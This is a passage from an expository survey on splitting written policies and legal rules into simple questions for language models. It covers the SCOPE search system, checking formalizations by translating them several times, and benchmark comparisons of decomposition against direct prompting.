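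In the system's most common real error, it recorded only that one thing belonged to another and left out the permission or duty. The same check couldn't catch this error because there was no rule for the model to judge. A separate automatic test for missing rules flagged 11 sentences, 10 of which contained errors. For a decomposition, comparing each question with the rule can reveal invented conditions and changed meanings. To find omitted conditions, a reviewer has to check that each phrase of the rule is covered by a question.

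## Generating a decomposition with models and refining it

Checking a decomposition by reading it against its rule requires predicting what every question and connective will do. Running the decomposition on cases and examining the wrong verdicts is often easier. The trace shows which answers led to each wrong verdict.

SCOPE, a system Mazza and Levi published in October 2026, automates this process. JevAct's repair step also fixed code after a trial run, but SCOPE can change the questions and the code together, and it writes new cases to test them.

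### Questions, extractors and code

A SCOPE program contains questions with a fixed set of answers, usually yes and no. It also contains *extractors*, exact functions that return a number or a passage from the case, such as a word count or the last reply in a conversation. Python code calls both and computes the verdict.

The code also selects the text to send with each question. Under one policy, a support agent must hand a customer over to a human once the customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, and not before. To check a conversation, the program sends the model the whole conversation with the question of whether the customer has raised the same unresolved request three times. It then sends only the agent's last reply with the question of whether the agent handed the customer over. The agent acted correctly if the two answers match.

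The answering model is cheap, runs with reasoning switched off, and returns only an answer. Programs score well only if this model can answer their questions, so the search favors simple questions.

### The search

The search starts with the policy as a single question and 39 to 103 human-labelled cases. Claude Opus 4.8 does the analysis and writing. Each round has five steps.

1. **Run.** The program decides every labelled case, and the system saves the traces.
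2. **Diagnose.** For each wrong verdict, Claude replays the code on the saved answers and works out which answers would have had to differ. It then reads the text that came with those questions. If the model misjudged the right text, the question needs better wording. If the program sent the wrong text or combined good answers badly, the code is at fault.
3. **Revise.** Claude can reword, split, add or remove questions, move a condition from a question to an extractor or back, and rewrite the code. It also looks at similar cases that the program got right, so that a repair doesn't break them.
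4. **Write counterexamples.** Claude compares the revised program with the policy and writes cases on which the two probably disagree. Up to three target the program as a whole, for example an exception that the code leaves out. Up to one more per question targets wording that has drifted from the policy.
5. **Label them.** A separate call to Claude applies the full policy to each new case without seeing the intended verdict. The case joins the labelled ones only if the two verdicts agree.

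Every revision must follow from something in the policy. If the program missed a judgmental phrase in a case, Claude has to find the part of the policy that covers the phrase and state that part better, rather than just add the phrase to a question.

The counterexamples can expose omitted conditions that a fixed set of cases doesn't test. Suppose every labelled applicant under the disaster policy lives in a county with a declared disaster. A program without the county question could still score 100%. A model that reads both the policy and the program can notice the omission and write an application from a county without a declared disaster. The idea comes from program synthesis, where a solver checks each candidate program and returns an input on which the program fails. In SCOPE, a model reading the policy replaces the solver.

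If several rounds bring no improvement, the search goes back to the best program so far and has to try a substantially different change. It stops when a program gets 98% of the current cases right, or after eight rounds. Scores from different rounds aren't comparable because the set of cases grows, so SCOPE keeps the program that scores best on the original human-labelled cases. This final choice brings back some of the weakness that the counterexamples were meant to remove, because a program that handles a rare exception doesn't score higher for it unless one of the original cases involves that exception.

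### The Coaching program

In the Coaching task, a fitness app sends its users short messages, and an automated critic accepts or rejects each one. The program audits the critic. A message must have fewer than 18 words, be a single sentence, recommend a concrete action, be safe, avoid judgmental language, avoid points and rankings, and suit the user's situation if the app has recorded one. The verdict is "Pass" if the critic accepted a good message, "Fail" if it rejected a bad one for valid reasons, and "Bug" if it made a mistake.

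Here is a shortened version of one program from the middle of a search. The real questions are much longer because they include the definitions.

```python
def audit(message, critic_verdict, reasons):
    too_long = len(message.split()) >= 18
    several = has_multiple_sentences(message)
    complies = ask("Does it meet the other five requirements?", message)
    bad = too_long or several or not complies

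    if bad != (critic_verdict == "Fail"):
        return "Bug"                      # the critic reached the wrong verdict
    if not bad:
        return "Bug" if reasons else "Pass"
    if not reasons:
        return "Bug"                      # a rejection needs a reason
    for reason in reasons:
        if reason.requirement == "word count":
            valid = too_long
        elif reason.requirement == "sentence count":
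            valid = several
        else:
            valid = ask("Is this reason valid?", message, reason)
        if not valid:
            return "Bug"
    return "Fail"
```

Suppose the message is "You always miss the warm up" and the critic rejects it as judgmental, citing "you always". The message is short and has one sentence, but the model answers no to the first question, so the message is bad and the critic is right to reject it. The model then answers that the critic's reason is valid, and the program returns "Fail". Suppose instead that the message encourages the user to keep a top-10% ranking, and the critic again rejects it for the words "you always". The critic is right to reject it, because rankings aren't allowed, but the reason is invalid, so the program returns "Bug".

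The first question covers five requirements, which goes against the advice to test one fact per question. Another Coaching program that SCOPE produced has a separate question for each requirement.

The extractors have problems too. To detect several sentences, the function looks for a semicolon, or for a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space and a capital letter, so it would find two sentences in both "Stretch gently; breathe slowly" and "Walk with Dr. Lee today". An exact function always gives the same result for the same text, but someone still has to check that it measures what the rule means.

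One counterexample exposed a flaw in this program's code. The message was "Raise your arms slowly overhead. Lower them back down with control." The critic correctly rejected it for having several sentences, but wrongly described them as three statements joined by semicolons. Under the policy, a correct verdict with false evidence is a "Bug". The program returned "Fail" because, for word and sentence counts, its code checks only whether the violation exists, not whether the evidence is true. Rewording the two questions could not have fixed this.

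One counterexample for the support policy tested the wording of a single question. A customer asks for a refund because a blender hasn't arrived, and the agent suggests checking the tracking page. The customer replies that the page now shows someone signed for the parcel and that they still want a refund. After asking the neighbors without success, they request the refund a third time. Under the policy, a message doesn't count if it adds "new information that changes the situation". The question covered only information that changes the customer's need or the underlying problem, so the program counted all three requests and concluded that the agent should have called in a human. According to Claude's label, the signature turned a lost parcel into a disputed delivery, so the second message doesn't count and the agent was right not to call in a human.

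### Results on four tasks

Mazza and Levi tested SCOPE on four tasks, with people's labels as the standard.

| Task | What the program decides | Training cases | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | Whether the critic judged a fitness message correctly | 103 | 71 |
| Escalation | Whether a support agent called in a human exactly when required | 85 | 286 |
| Plan | Whether a research agent's plan uses only available tools, names them in general terms and ends with the right marker | 82 | 81 |
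| Tile-match | Which tiles on a financial dashboard a user's message refers to | 39 | 124 |

In the Plan cases, the plan takes up a few hundred characters of a record that runs to tens of thousands. In Tile-match, the right answer may be several tiles or none, so the score is the number of tiles that appear in both the program's answer and the right answer, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, if the right tiles are A and B and the program returns B and C, the score is one third.

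The three answering models were, from weakest to strongest, GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The comparison included two methods that improve a prompt without splitting the task. GEPA rewrites the instructions based on failures, and MIPROv2 searches for good instructions and worked examples. AFlow searches for programs that make several model calls, but it isn't designed to split the policy. CheckEval scores the share of "yes" answers, and RLIE learns a weight for each rule. Both handle only two-way verdicts, so they were tested on only two tasks. These are the results with GPT-5.4 nano, averaged over three searches.

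| Task | Direct prompting | GEPA | MIPROv2 | CheckEval | RLIE | AFlow | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 | – | – | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Escalation | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Plan | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Tile-match | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.56 | – | – | 0.68 | 0.78 |

SCOPE improved on direct prompting by 25 to 40 points. AFlow was ahead on Escalation, both here and with GPT-5.4 mini (0.92 against 0.89). This may be because AFlow could write instructions asking the model to reason first, while the other methods had to return an answer with no reasoning.

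CheckEval and RLIE did little better than guessing on Escalation. One reason may be that no set of weights can express the verdict, which depends on whether two answers match. The job rule with two alternative pairs of qualifications had the same problem. However, RLIE reached 0.92 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, presumably because a stronger model can apply rules that already contain the comparison.

SCOPE's advantage shrank as the answering model improved. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, SCOPE led only on Escalation (0.95) and tied with at least one simpler method on every other task. From the weakest answering model to the strongest, SCOPE's average score rose by 0.09 and the better prompt optimiser's rose by 0.26. A company that already uses a strong model therefore has less to gain from splitting a policy.

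For Coaching with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the search ended with a single undivided question. Better wording raised accuracy from 0.87 to 0.93, and MIPROv2 also reached 0.93. Because the search starts from the undivided policy and can always keep it, SCOPE acts as a prompt optimiser when splitting doesn't help.

The test sets are small. With 71 cases, one case changes accuracy by 1.4 points, and a measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about eight points. SCOPE's lead over AFlow on Coaching is only one or two cases. Its lead on Plan, about ten of 81 cases, is more convincing.

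### Moving the program to other models

A program that relies on simple questions should also work with models other than the one used in the search. To test this, Mazza and Levi ran the programs they had found with GPT-5.4 nano on five open models without changing them. Compared with the same models reading the whole policy, scores rose by an average of about 0.11 on the first three tasks and 0.33 on Tile-match. Only one of the 20 combinations of model and task got worse, by 0.04. The table compares the two best open models with two large reasoning models that read the whole policy.

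| Model | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with SCOPE's program | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-235B with SCOPE's program | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The reasoning models did clearly better on Coaching, and the small models did clearly better on Tile-match. The comparison somewhat favors the programs, because the search had tuned them on labelled cases while the reasoning models received only the original policy.

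Asking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 9 to 47 times as much as running a program. Much of the difference comes from token prices. Gemini's input tokens cost about 13 times as much as the calculation assumes for the cheap model's, and the many tokens a reasoning model writes are also billed. On Coaching the ratio was below 13 because the program sends much of the same text several times. Decomposition saves money here by making a cheap model good enough, not by reducing the amount of text read. The calculation leaves out the cost of the search, in which Claude Opus 4.8 works for up to eight rounds, so the savings cover that cost only if the policy is applied to enough cases.

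The two programs' verdicts were also more consistent. Over five runs on the Tile-match cases, 5% to 7% of their verdicts changed at least once, compared with 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 37% for GPT-5.5. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from splitting the task, because the small models also had their reasoning switched off and there is no figure for the same models reading the whole policy.

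### What the counterexamples add

To measure the effect of the counterexamples, Mazza and Levi ran the search five times with them and five times without, using GPT-5.4 nano.

| | Coaching | Escalation | Plan | Tile-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without counterexamples | 0.783 | 0.816 | 0.813 | 0.744 |
| With counterexamples | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.865 | 0.782 |

The counterexamples added four to six points on three tasks and nothing on Escalation. The result is solid for Plan (p = 0.005) but weaker for Coaching (p = 0.033) and Tile-match (p = 0.045), particularly since there were four comparisons. Even without counterexamples, the programs scored 18 to 36 points higher than direct prompting, so most of the gain came from running drafts on labelled cases and repairing what failed.

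Counterexamples may matter more in practice than in these tests. The test cases come from the same collections as the training cases, so an exception that is rare in training is probably rare in testing too, and a program that ignores it scores almost as well.

The main risk is that a counterexample's label may be wrong. The method trusts the label because two separate readings of the policy agree on it, but Claude Opus 4.8 produces both readings. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that even different models agree somewhat more often on wrong answers if they come from the same company, and asking one model twice is an extreme case of this. The blender label, for example, could be wrong because many support managers would say that this customer asked for the same refund three times. If the company's own manager reads the policy that way, the counterexample introduces a mistake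 into the program, and the search can't detect it unless one of the human-labelled cases happens to contradict it.

Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program's correctness depends on how the labelling model interprets the policy. Both work for Plurai, a company in this business, and they assembled the four test collections themselves. They have released the data, so others can repeat the tests.

### Translating a case several times

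Another way to find errors, without labels, is to have several models translate the same text into logic and use a solver to check whether the results are equivalent. LDPC's vote among its own formulas was a small-scale version of this.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues, 2026) describes a service sold by Amazon Web Services that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. A language model translates the policy into logical rules once, and people can then inspect and correct them. For each answer, three models separately translate what the customer said and what the chatbot concluded, using the variables in those rules. If the translations agree, a solver determines whether the conclusion follows from the rules; otherwise, the service reports that the answer is ambiguous.

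The individual case is therefore translated three times, but the rule only once. In terms of decomposition, the repeated translations check the sub-answers but not the formula that combines them.

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about government documents, three times each. They had labelled 377 of the answers as valid and 186 as not valid. Nobody had corrected the translated policies.

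| Translations that must agree | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Two of three | 191 | 14 | 6.8 |
| Three of three | 169 | 10 | 5.6 |

Requiring full agreement removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, along with almost half of the right ones. The study emphasises "soundness", the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, which rose from 98.4% to 99.4%. A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The last column is more useful to someone who has just received an approval, and it improved much less. The trade-off may still be worthwhile for a bank or an airline, which can send unapproved answers to an employee.

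All three models had agreed on the ten wrong approvals that remained. They may have misread some of the cases in the same way, and in others the error may have been in the only translation of the policy.

One of the study's examples shows how much can depend on that translation. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy $1 credits for 60 cents each, in multiples of five, and use them for up to half of the admission, but using them limits the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense". A senior with $35.40 asks about visiting in the low season, and the chatbot replies that this isn't enough money.

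1. Without credits, the visit costs $37.50 × 0.6 + $10 = $32.50, or $35.75 with tax. That is 35 cents too much.
2. With credits, the admission is $37.50 × 0.75 + $10 = $38.125. The visitor buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the other $23.125 in cash, which comes to $32.125, or $35.34 with tax. That is within the budget.

The service reports that the chatbot's answer doesn't follow from the policy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, which missed the second calculation, accepted the answer. But the calculation applies the tax to what the visitor spends. If the tax applies to the admission price instead, it is $3.81, the total is $35.94, and the chatbot was right. "Final expense" could mean either amount. All three translations of the conversation would be the same under both readings, because they record only that the visitor is a senior with $35.40 in the low season and that the answer was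 no.

People can correct such a reading, as An and colleagues did with Ryanair's refund policy. Without corrections, the service approved 11 of 44 valid answers and 2 of 18 other answers. After several hours of corrections to the rules, it approved 20 of the valid answers and none of the others. Corrections improved both figures, whereas agreement improved one and worsened the other. The test had only 62 cases, and the team had held back only about a third of them while making the corrections.

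The solver helped find some of the mistakes. Under a rule near the beginning of the policy, passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later part lists exceptions, including passengers the airline refused to board. The translation included both rules but didn't connect them, so they contradicted each other for a passenger who was refused boarding. The solver reported the facts as impossible and identified the two conflicting rules. If the translation had left out the later part altogether, there would have been no contradiction to report.

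### Translating the rule several times

Agreement among models can test the formula only if several of them translate the rule itself. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models each turn ten provisions of EU law into trees of "and", "or" and "not". They then used a solver to list the cases where each pair of trees gives different results.

They illustrate the method with an invented rule. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. The rule lists two grounds, the end of the retention period and a request for erasure, but leaves unclear whether one is enough. Let B stand for the legal basis, P for the end of the period and E for the request. One model might write "B and not (P or E)" and another "B and not (P and E)". The solver finds that the formulas disagree whenever B holds and exactly one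 of P and E does. A language model turns this into a story in which a hospital has a legal basis for keeping a patient's records, the retention period ended last month, and the patient hasn't asked for erasure. A lawyer can say, without reading either formula, whether the hospital may keep the records.

Real trees don't use the same letters for the same conditions, so Claude Opus 4.6 first matched the conditions that mean the same thing. The researchers looked through its matches and found most of them accurate and some missing, but they didn't measure the error rate. Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough conditions in common, only about half were equivalent. Two trees could have almost the same structure and still disagree on many cases, so it's risky to judge a formula by how similar it looks to another.

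The most striking disagreement was over Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits systems that infer people's race from biometric data, with an exception for labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" and for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Four models treated law enforcement as an exception on its own, while four others also required the data to be lawfully acquired. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause. A vote would not settle which reading is right, and a developer who had used only one model would not have learned that the clause could be read both ways.

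### When the majority is wrong

Agreement among translations is less reliable for choosing a formula than for finding doubtful ones. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026), also from Amazon, gives an example from cloud computing. A safety rule requires all methods in a stage of an interface to have logging enabled. A model translated the rule ten times, and the results fell into four groups of equivalent formulas. The largest group, with four translations, required every method in a stage to log, so a stage with no methods would pass. A group of three also required the stage to have at least one method. The smaller group was right, because Amazon's platform treats a stage with no logging as a violation.

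Acar and Goldweber collected ten translations for each of 64 such rules. For 44 rules, all ten were equivalent. For the other 20, an expert compared the formula from the largest group of equivalent translations with how the platform behaves. The formula matched the intended rule in eight cases, was too strict in seven and allowed violations in five.

Their alternative sorts the formulas from strict to loose. It starts with a strict formula that a model accepts as safe, then considers each looser one in turn. The solver works out which additional cases the looser formula would allow, and the model judges only whether those cases meet the rule. In the logging example, the additional cases are stages with no methods. The model found nothing in the rule that permits them, so the search kept the strict formula. Only a mistaken "yes" can let a violation through, because a mistaken "no" leaves the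 formula stricter than necessary.

This method let no violations through in the 20 cases and matched the intended rule in 18. When the same model judged each formula as a whole, it chose an unsafe one in five cases and rejected every formula in six. A narrow question about a few cases was easier to answer than a broad one about a formula, which is also the reason for splitting rules into simple questions.

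How much a model's translations disagree also indicates how far to trust the majority. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each text ten times and grouped the translations that agreed. When one group dominated, it was usually right. When the translations were more divided, the right one was often in the second-largest group, so they had a model choose between the top two. When the translations were scattered, they merged the leading ones or discarded the text.

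### Misreadings that every translation shares

If every model makes the same mistake, no method based on agreement will find it. Vernie and Grabmair found an example in the EU directive on unfair contract terms, which protects consumers from terms that the parties didn't negotiate individually. The directive says that a term written in advance, which the consumer therefore couldn't influence, always counts as not individually negotiated. It also says that a seller who claims to have negotiated a standard term must prove it. Kimi K2.5 required both conditions, while GLM-5.1 accepted either, and the solver detected the difference. But both models had also treated the statement about terms written in advance as the definition of "not individually negotiated", when it describes only one way for a term to count as such. The comparison didn't reveal this mistake because both trees contained it.

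Different models may often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Writing a formula is a different task, but a misleading "and" in a statute could likewise lead several models to the same error.

The larger of Acar and Goldweber's two tests contains more direct evidence. It covered 152 rules on which the translations disagreed, and a review of the chosen formulas flagged 13 of them. In ten of these cases, none of the translations was strict enough, even though the prompt had asked for ten different ones, so no way of choosing among them could have produced a safe formula. In the smaller test, all ten translations agreed on 44 rules. These could also contain shared mistakes, but the reported accuracies cover only the other 20 rules.

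SCOPE's counterexamples can expose a shared mistake because they test a program against the policy rather than against other programs, but only if the labelling model doesn't make the same mistake. Labels from people are a better safeguard, and the two approaches can be combined so that people label the cases that matter most. For example, a lawyer can decide the hospital story once, and a search like SCOPE's can then use it as a labelled case to correct the formula. Vernie and Grabmair are working on a loop that feeds such stories back to the models that write the formulas.

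*NeuroSTAR* (2026) already uses disagreement to drive revision, without involving people. Several models translate a requirement into a logic for events over time, and the system shows them where their formulas differ until they settle on one. It got 96.4% and 100% right on two sets of test requirements, after its developers removed almost half of the original benchmark data as ambiguous or inconsistent. With laws, its main difficulty was finding the basic statements from which to build the formulas. LDPC had the same trouble. Its models combined given questions well but often failed to write the right ones.

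## What the gain in accuracy depends on

Even with good questions and a correct formula, splitting a rule doesn't always beat direct prompting. In the tests described so far, splitting added 25 to 40 points for GPT-5.4 nano on four policies, but GPT-4 got four fewer of the 54 cases right on the J.Crew task. The difference might come from the strength of the answering model, the structure of the rule, or extra resources that only the split system had, such as more calls, solved examples or code. Most studies vary several of these at once, so a large gain often has more than one possible cause.

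### Three rules and eleven models

Sadowski and Chudziak tested their rule engine with eleven models on three tasks, each with 94 test cases.

- Hearsay: under US evidence law, a statement is hearsay if someone made it out of court and a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true. If a witness testifies that Susan told her Tom was in town, that is hearsay when the point is to prove that Tom was in town. If Arthur said in English that Mary robbed the bank, that isn't hearsay when the point is to prove that Arthur knew English.
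- Method application: the question is whether a scientific abstract describes a method being used for a task, or only mentions the two together, for instance to compare them.
- Clinical trial eligibility: the question is whether a claim about who can join a trial follows from its criteria. If the trial excludes people with claustrophobia, it follows that people with an irrational fear of confined spaces can't take part.

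The main baseline was few-shot prompting, here direct prompting with four or five solved cases in the prompt. The table gives percentages averaged over all models and tasks. Precision is the share of "yes" verdicts that are right, recall is the share of true "yes" cases the system finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 78.4 | 85.3 | 69.0 | 75.2 |
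| Chain of thought | 77.6 | 85.7 | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| Sub-answers, verdict by the model | 73.6 | 77.7 | 71.2 | 70.1 |
| Sub-answers, verdict by the engine | 80.0 | 79.4 | 84.7 | 79.8 |

Sadowski and Chudziak emphasise a statistically significant gain of 4.6 points in F1 over few-shot prompting (p = 0.007). But accuracy rose by only 1.6 points, or one to two cases per task. F1 rose more because it gives no credit for a correct "no", and the version with the engine answered "yes" more often. On the eligibility task, where the correct answer is "yes" in half the cases, a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 66.7. Few-shot prompting averaged 70.8 on that task, and the version with the engine averaged 74.4.

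The split system therefore found more of the cases that met the rule, but also approved more that didn't. That makes it better suited to screening, where a person reviews the approvals, than to an office that pays out on the verdict alone. The rise in recall is surprising because all three rules join their conditions with "and", so a single mistaken "no" rejects the case. Presumably the models answered "yes" to individual assertions more readily than to the rule as a whole.

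The next table shows how much the engine version changed each model's F1 compared with few-shot prompting, in points.

| Model | Hearsay | Method application | Eligibility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | +19.5 | +14.1 | +0.8 | +11.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | +7.2 | +19.1 | +6.1 | +10.8 |
| o3 | +17.2 | +1.5 | +11.9 | +10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.1 | +14.5 | +6.4 | +8.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.0 | +20.6 | −4.3 | +6.4 |
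| GPT-5 Mini | +10.7 | −6.6 | +15.1 | +6.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | +0.1 | +10.2 | −6.3 | +1.3 |
| Kimi K2 | −3.8 | +2.7 | +4.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.9 | +11.9 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −5.3 | −2.5 | +6.3 | −0.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | −16.1 | −5.7 | +3.6 | −6.1 |
| All models | +2.8 | +7.3 | +3.6 | +4.6 |

Only the gain on method application is statistically significant by itself. Sadowski and Chudziak conclude that splitting needs a capable model, because Claude Sonnet gained far more than the smaller Haiku, and Gemini Pro more than Flash. The GPT-5 models don't fit that pattern, since Nano, the smallest, gained the most of all. Many models also gained on one task and lost on another, so a company can't predict how a model will do on one rule from its size or its result on another rule.

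When the models gave the verdict themselves from their sub-answers, they scored five points lower than with few-shot prompting. Using code to combine the sub-answers more than made up for this loss, but the benefit varied by task. Code added 19.9 points for eligibility, 8.5 for method application and only 0.7 for hearsay. On hearsay, seven of the eleven models did better when they gave the verdict themselves, and the average gain is positive only because DeepSeek did so badly without code. Hearsay has the longest of the three formulas, with five conditions, but the difficulty in that task is working out what a statement is meant to prove, and code can't help with that.

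Extra questions also lowered accuracy in one variant, where the model judged both some assertions and their opposites, for example that a statement came from outside the court and that it came from inside. F1 fell by 5.0 points on average and by 10.3 on eligibility, although the same technique had helped in the pair's earlier work with older models.

### Rules that only say "and"

In published reviews from April and May 2026, three anonymous reviewers for the journal *Semantic Web* asked for a major revision of Sadowski and Chudziak's paper. The first objected that the tested rules only join extracted facts with "and", so the experiments don't support the paper's claim that its notation can express richer rules than simpler notations can. This reviewer asked for a task that needs the richer notation, or for more modest claims. The third asked whether Sadowski and Chudziak had seen the test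 data when they wrote the definitions, and noted that the test sets are so small that a few changed answers can move F1 considerably.

No author reply appears alongside the reviews, but the paper had already conceded their main point by stating that the effect on rules with "or", negation or nesting is unknown. The study therefore offers no evidence about formulas such as "A or (B and C)", where a model could well confuse the connectives.

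Splitting can only work if the written rule is enough to decide the case. In a fourth task, Sadowski and Chudziak tried to identify upper respiratory infections from lists of symptoms, using diagnostic criteria as the rule. Few-shot prompting had an F1 of 97.9, and the split system had 14.5. The model extracted the symptoms correctly, but the same symptoms fit several illnesses, and the written criteria can't be used to tell which is most likely.

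The gain also depends on which text the system splits. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had models judge whether a reference text fully or only partly supported an answer. In one dataset, the partial answers left out about half of what the reference covered. Splitting the answer into claims and checking each one was 7 to 16 points less accurate than using a plain rubric, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be correct. Splitting the reference and looking for each part in the answer was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than the rubric, but used about 28% more tokens.

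For a rule, the second approach means checking the application for each of the rule's conditions. Checking each statement in the application against the rule would miss a requirement that the applicant never mentions. Zhang's figures probably overstate the advantage, because the dataset's labels depended on the same omissions that this method checks for. When Zhang labelled 60 cases by hand with a looser standard, splitting the answer did slightly better than the rubric.

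### Weaker and stronger models

Other evidence fits the idea that weaker models gain more. Most of Chain of Logic's lead came from GPT-3.5, and the advantage that Mazza and Levi measured for SCOPE shrank as the answering model improved. In both cases, though, the decomposition changed along with the model.

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same hand-checked sub-questions for 1,433 factual questions. For example, one question asks which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its sub-questions ask for the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost of these. The models answered the original question directly, answered all the sub-questions in one reply, or answered each sub-question in a separate call. These are the average changes from direct prompting over six datasets,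 in points.

| Models | One reply | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models, 7 to 72 billion parameters | +10 to +12 | +5 to +14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

This is not strong evidence that only weaker models benefit, because the models also differed in whether they reasoned before answering. GPT-5.1 did so even in the direct version, while the direct prompt asked the smaller models for an answer in one step. The smaller models may have been able to write out intermediate steps only when given the sub-questions. The one-reply version also included solved examples that the direct version lacked. In addition, the questions tested what the models remembered, whereas a rule's sub-questions are about facts in the case file.

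Madhwal and colleagues found a different use for splitting with strong models. When the direct answer and the split answer disagreed, the direct answer was usually wrong, so disagreement can be used to choose which cases a person should check.

### A pilot on database queries

*Rethinking Decomposition*, from November 2026, holds more things constant. The task is to turn English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The researchers wrote 100 questions about an inventory of US bridges with about 1.2 million records, and used the same model, database description and checks on the finished query throughout.

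In the direct version, one call wrote the query. In the selective version, a managing model split only questions that needed at least two stages of calculation. In the forced version, it split every question except trivial lookups. After a split, separate calls wrote a query for each sub-question, and another call merged the queries. The table shows the percentage of queries that returned exactly the right result.

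| Model | Direct | Selective splitting | Forced splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90 | 85 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 80 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86 | 85 | 85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82 | 79 | 73 |

Splitting never improved accuracy, and forced splitting reduced it most for the weakest model. With GPT-4.1 mini, forced splitting fixed five failures and caused six new ones. The margin of error for the difference in accuracy runs from −7.5 to +5.5 points, so the pilot rules out a large gain but not a small one. Splitting also took longer, raising GPT-4.1 mini's average time per question from 6.1 seconds to 12.8 with selective splitting and 20.3 with forced splitting.

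Harder questions didn't clearly benefit either. On the hardest 20, forced splitting gained GPT-4.1 mini one question and cost GPT-4o two.

The researchers repeated the test with Claude models on 62 questions about two other databases. In the whole study, only one split version gave more exactly right results than direct prompting with the same model. Claude Haiku's score rose from 36.7% to 43.3% on one database, a gain of two questions out of 30. In that test, the stronger Claude Sonnet redid the merging whenever Haiku's first attempt failed.

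These results are weaker evidence about rules than they seem, because a model merged the parts. One question was which 15 states have the most bridges and how each state ranks by average bridge age. The merged query picked the 15 states first and then ranked them only against each other, when it should have ranked them among all states. A rule's formula is fixed in advance, so it doesn't have this problem. The pilot is good evidence against splitting a task when a model has to work out each time how to combine the parts.

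### Access control: 15.3% against 50.3%

One of the largest reported gains comes from *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026). The paper's system translates sentences such as "Nurses are allowed to read prescriptions" into Rego, a programming language for access rules. It first breaks each sentence into a decision (allow or deny), a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and a purpose, then writes the code from these parts. The system produced working code for 50.3% of 372 sentences, compared with 15.3% when Claude received the same sentences with a single short prompt.

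"Working" means that the code compiled, met a style checker's standards and gave the expected result on one test that should succeed and one that should fail. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say this doesn't prove that the code means the same as the sentence. If the code contains a condition that the test inputs left out, the system also adds the missing value so that the test can pass. The test then can't show that the condition belongs in the code.

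The two versions differed in much more than splitting.

| Resource | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and temperature | yes | yes |
| Sentence broken into parts | no | yes |
| List of valid field names and values | no | yes |
| Errors sent back for correction | no | up to three rounds |
| Checks for missing ownership and status conditions | no | yes |

The schema lists the valid names for the model to use in the code, and the rounds of correction let it repair code that fails to compile. Either could help a single prompt just as much, and the study did not test the schema and corrections together without the splitting.

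Most of the difference also came from sentences for which the single prompt returned no code. It returned code for only 77 of the 372, and 57 of those programs passed. The system returned code for 206, and 187 passed. On the 77 sentences that both attempted, the system passed on 70 (90.9%) and the single prompt on 57 (74.0%). So only 13 of the system's 130 extra successes came from writing better code for the same sentences. The other 117 came from sentences for which the single prompt returned no code, and a simple program that repeated the prompt in those cases might have recovered some of them.

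The remaining 13 may matter for security. The single prompt produced an active rule for only three of eight prohibitions, while the system produced one for seven. The single prompt also left out the ownership condition in three of five policies about people's own records, while the system included it in all five. But the system has a check for ownership conditions that would work just as well on code from a single prompt.

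### What a fair comparison holds equal

To isolate the effect of splitting, a study has to give both versions the same resources.

| Hold equal | How a difference can mislead |
|---|---|
| Model | A stronger model merged some of Haiku's split queries |
| Calls or tokens | Ten calls allow more reasoning than one |
| Labelled examples | SCOPE's search used labelled cases, while the reasoning models beside it saw only the policy |
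| Access to code | Code alone produced most of JevAct's gain on the airline tasks |
| Permission to reason | A split prompt may be the only one that lets the model write out steps |

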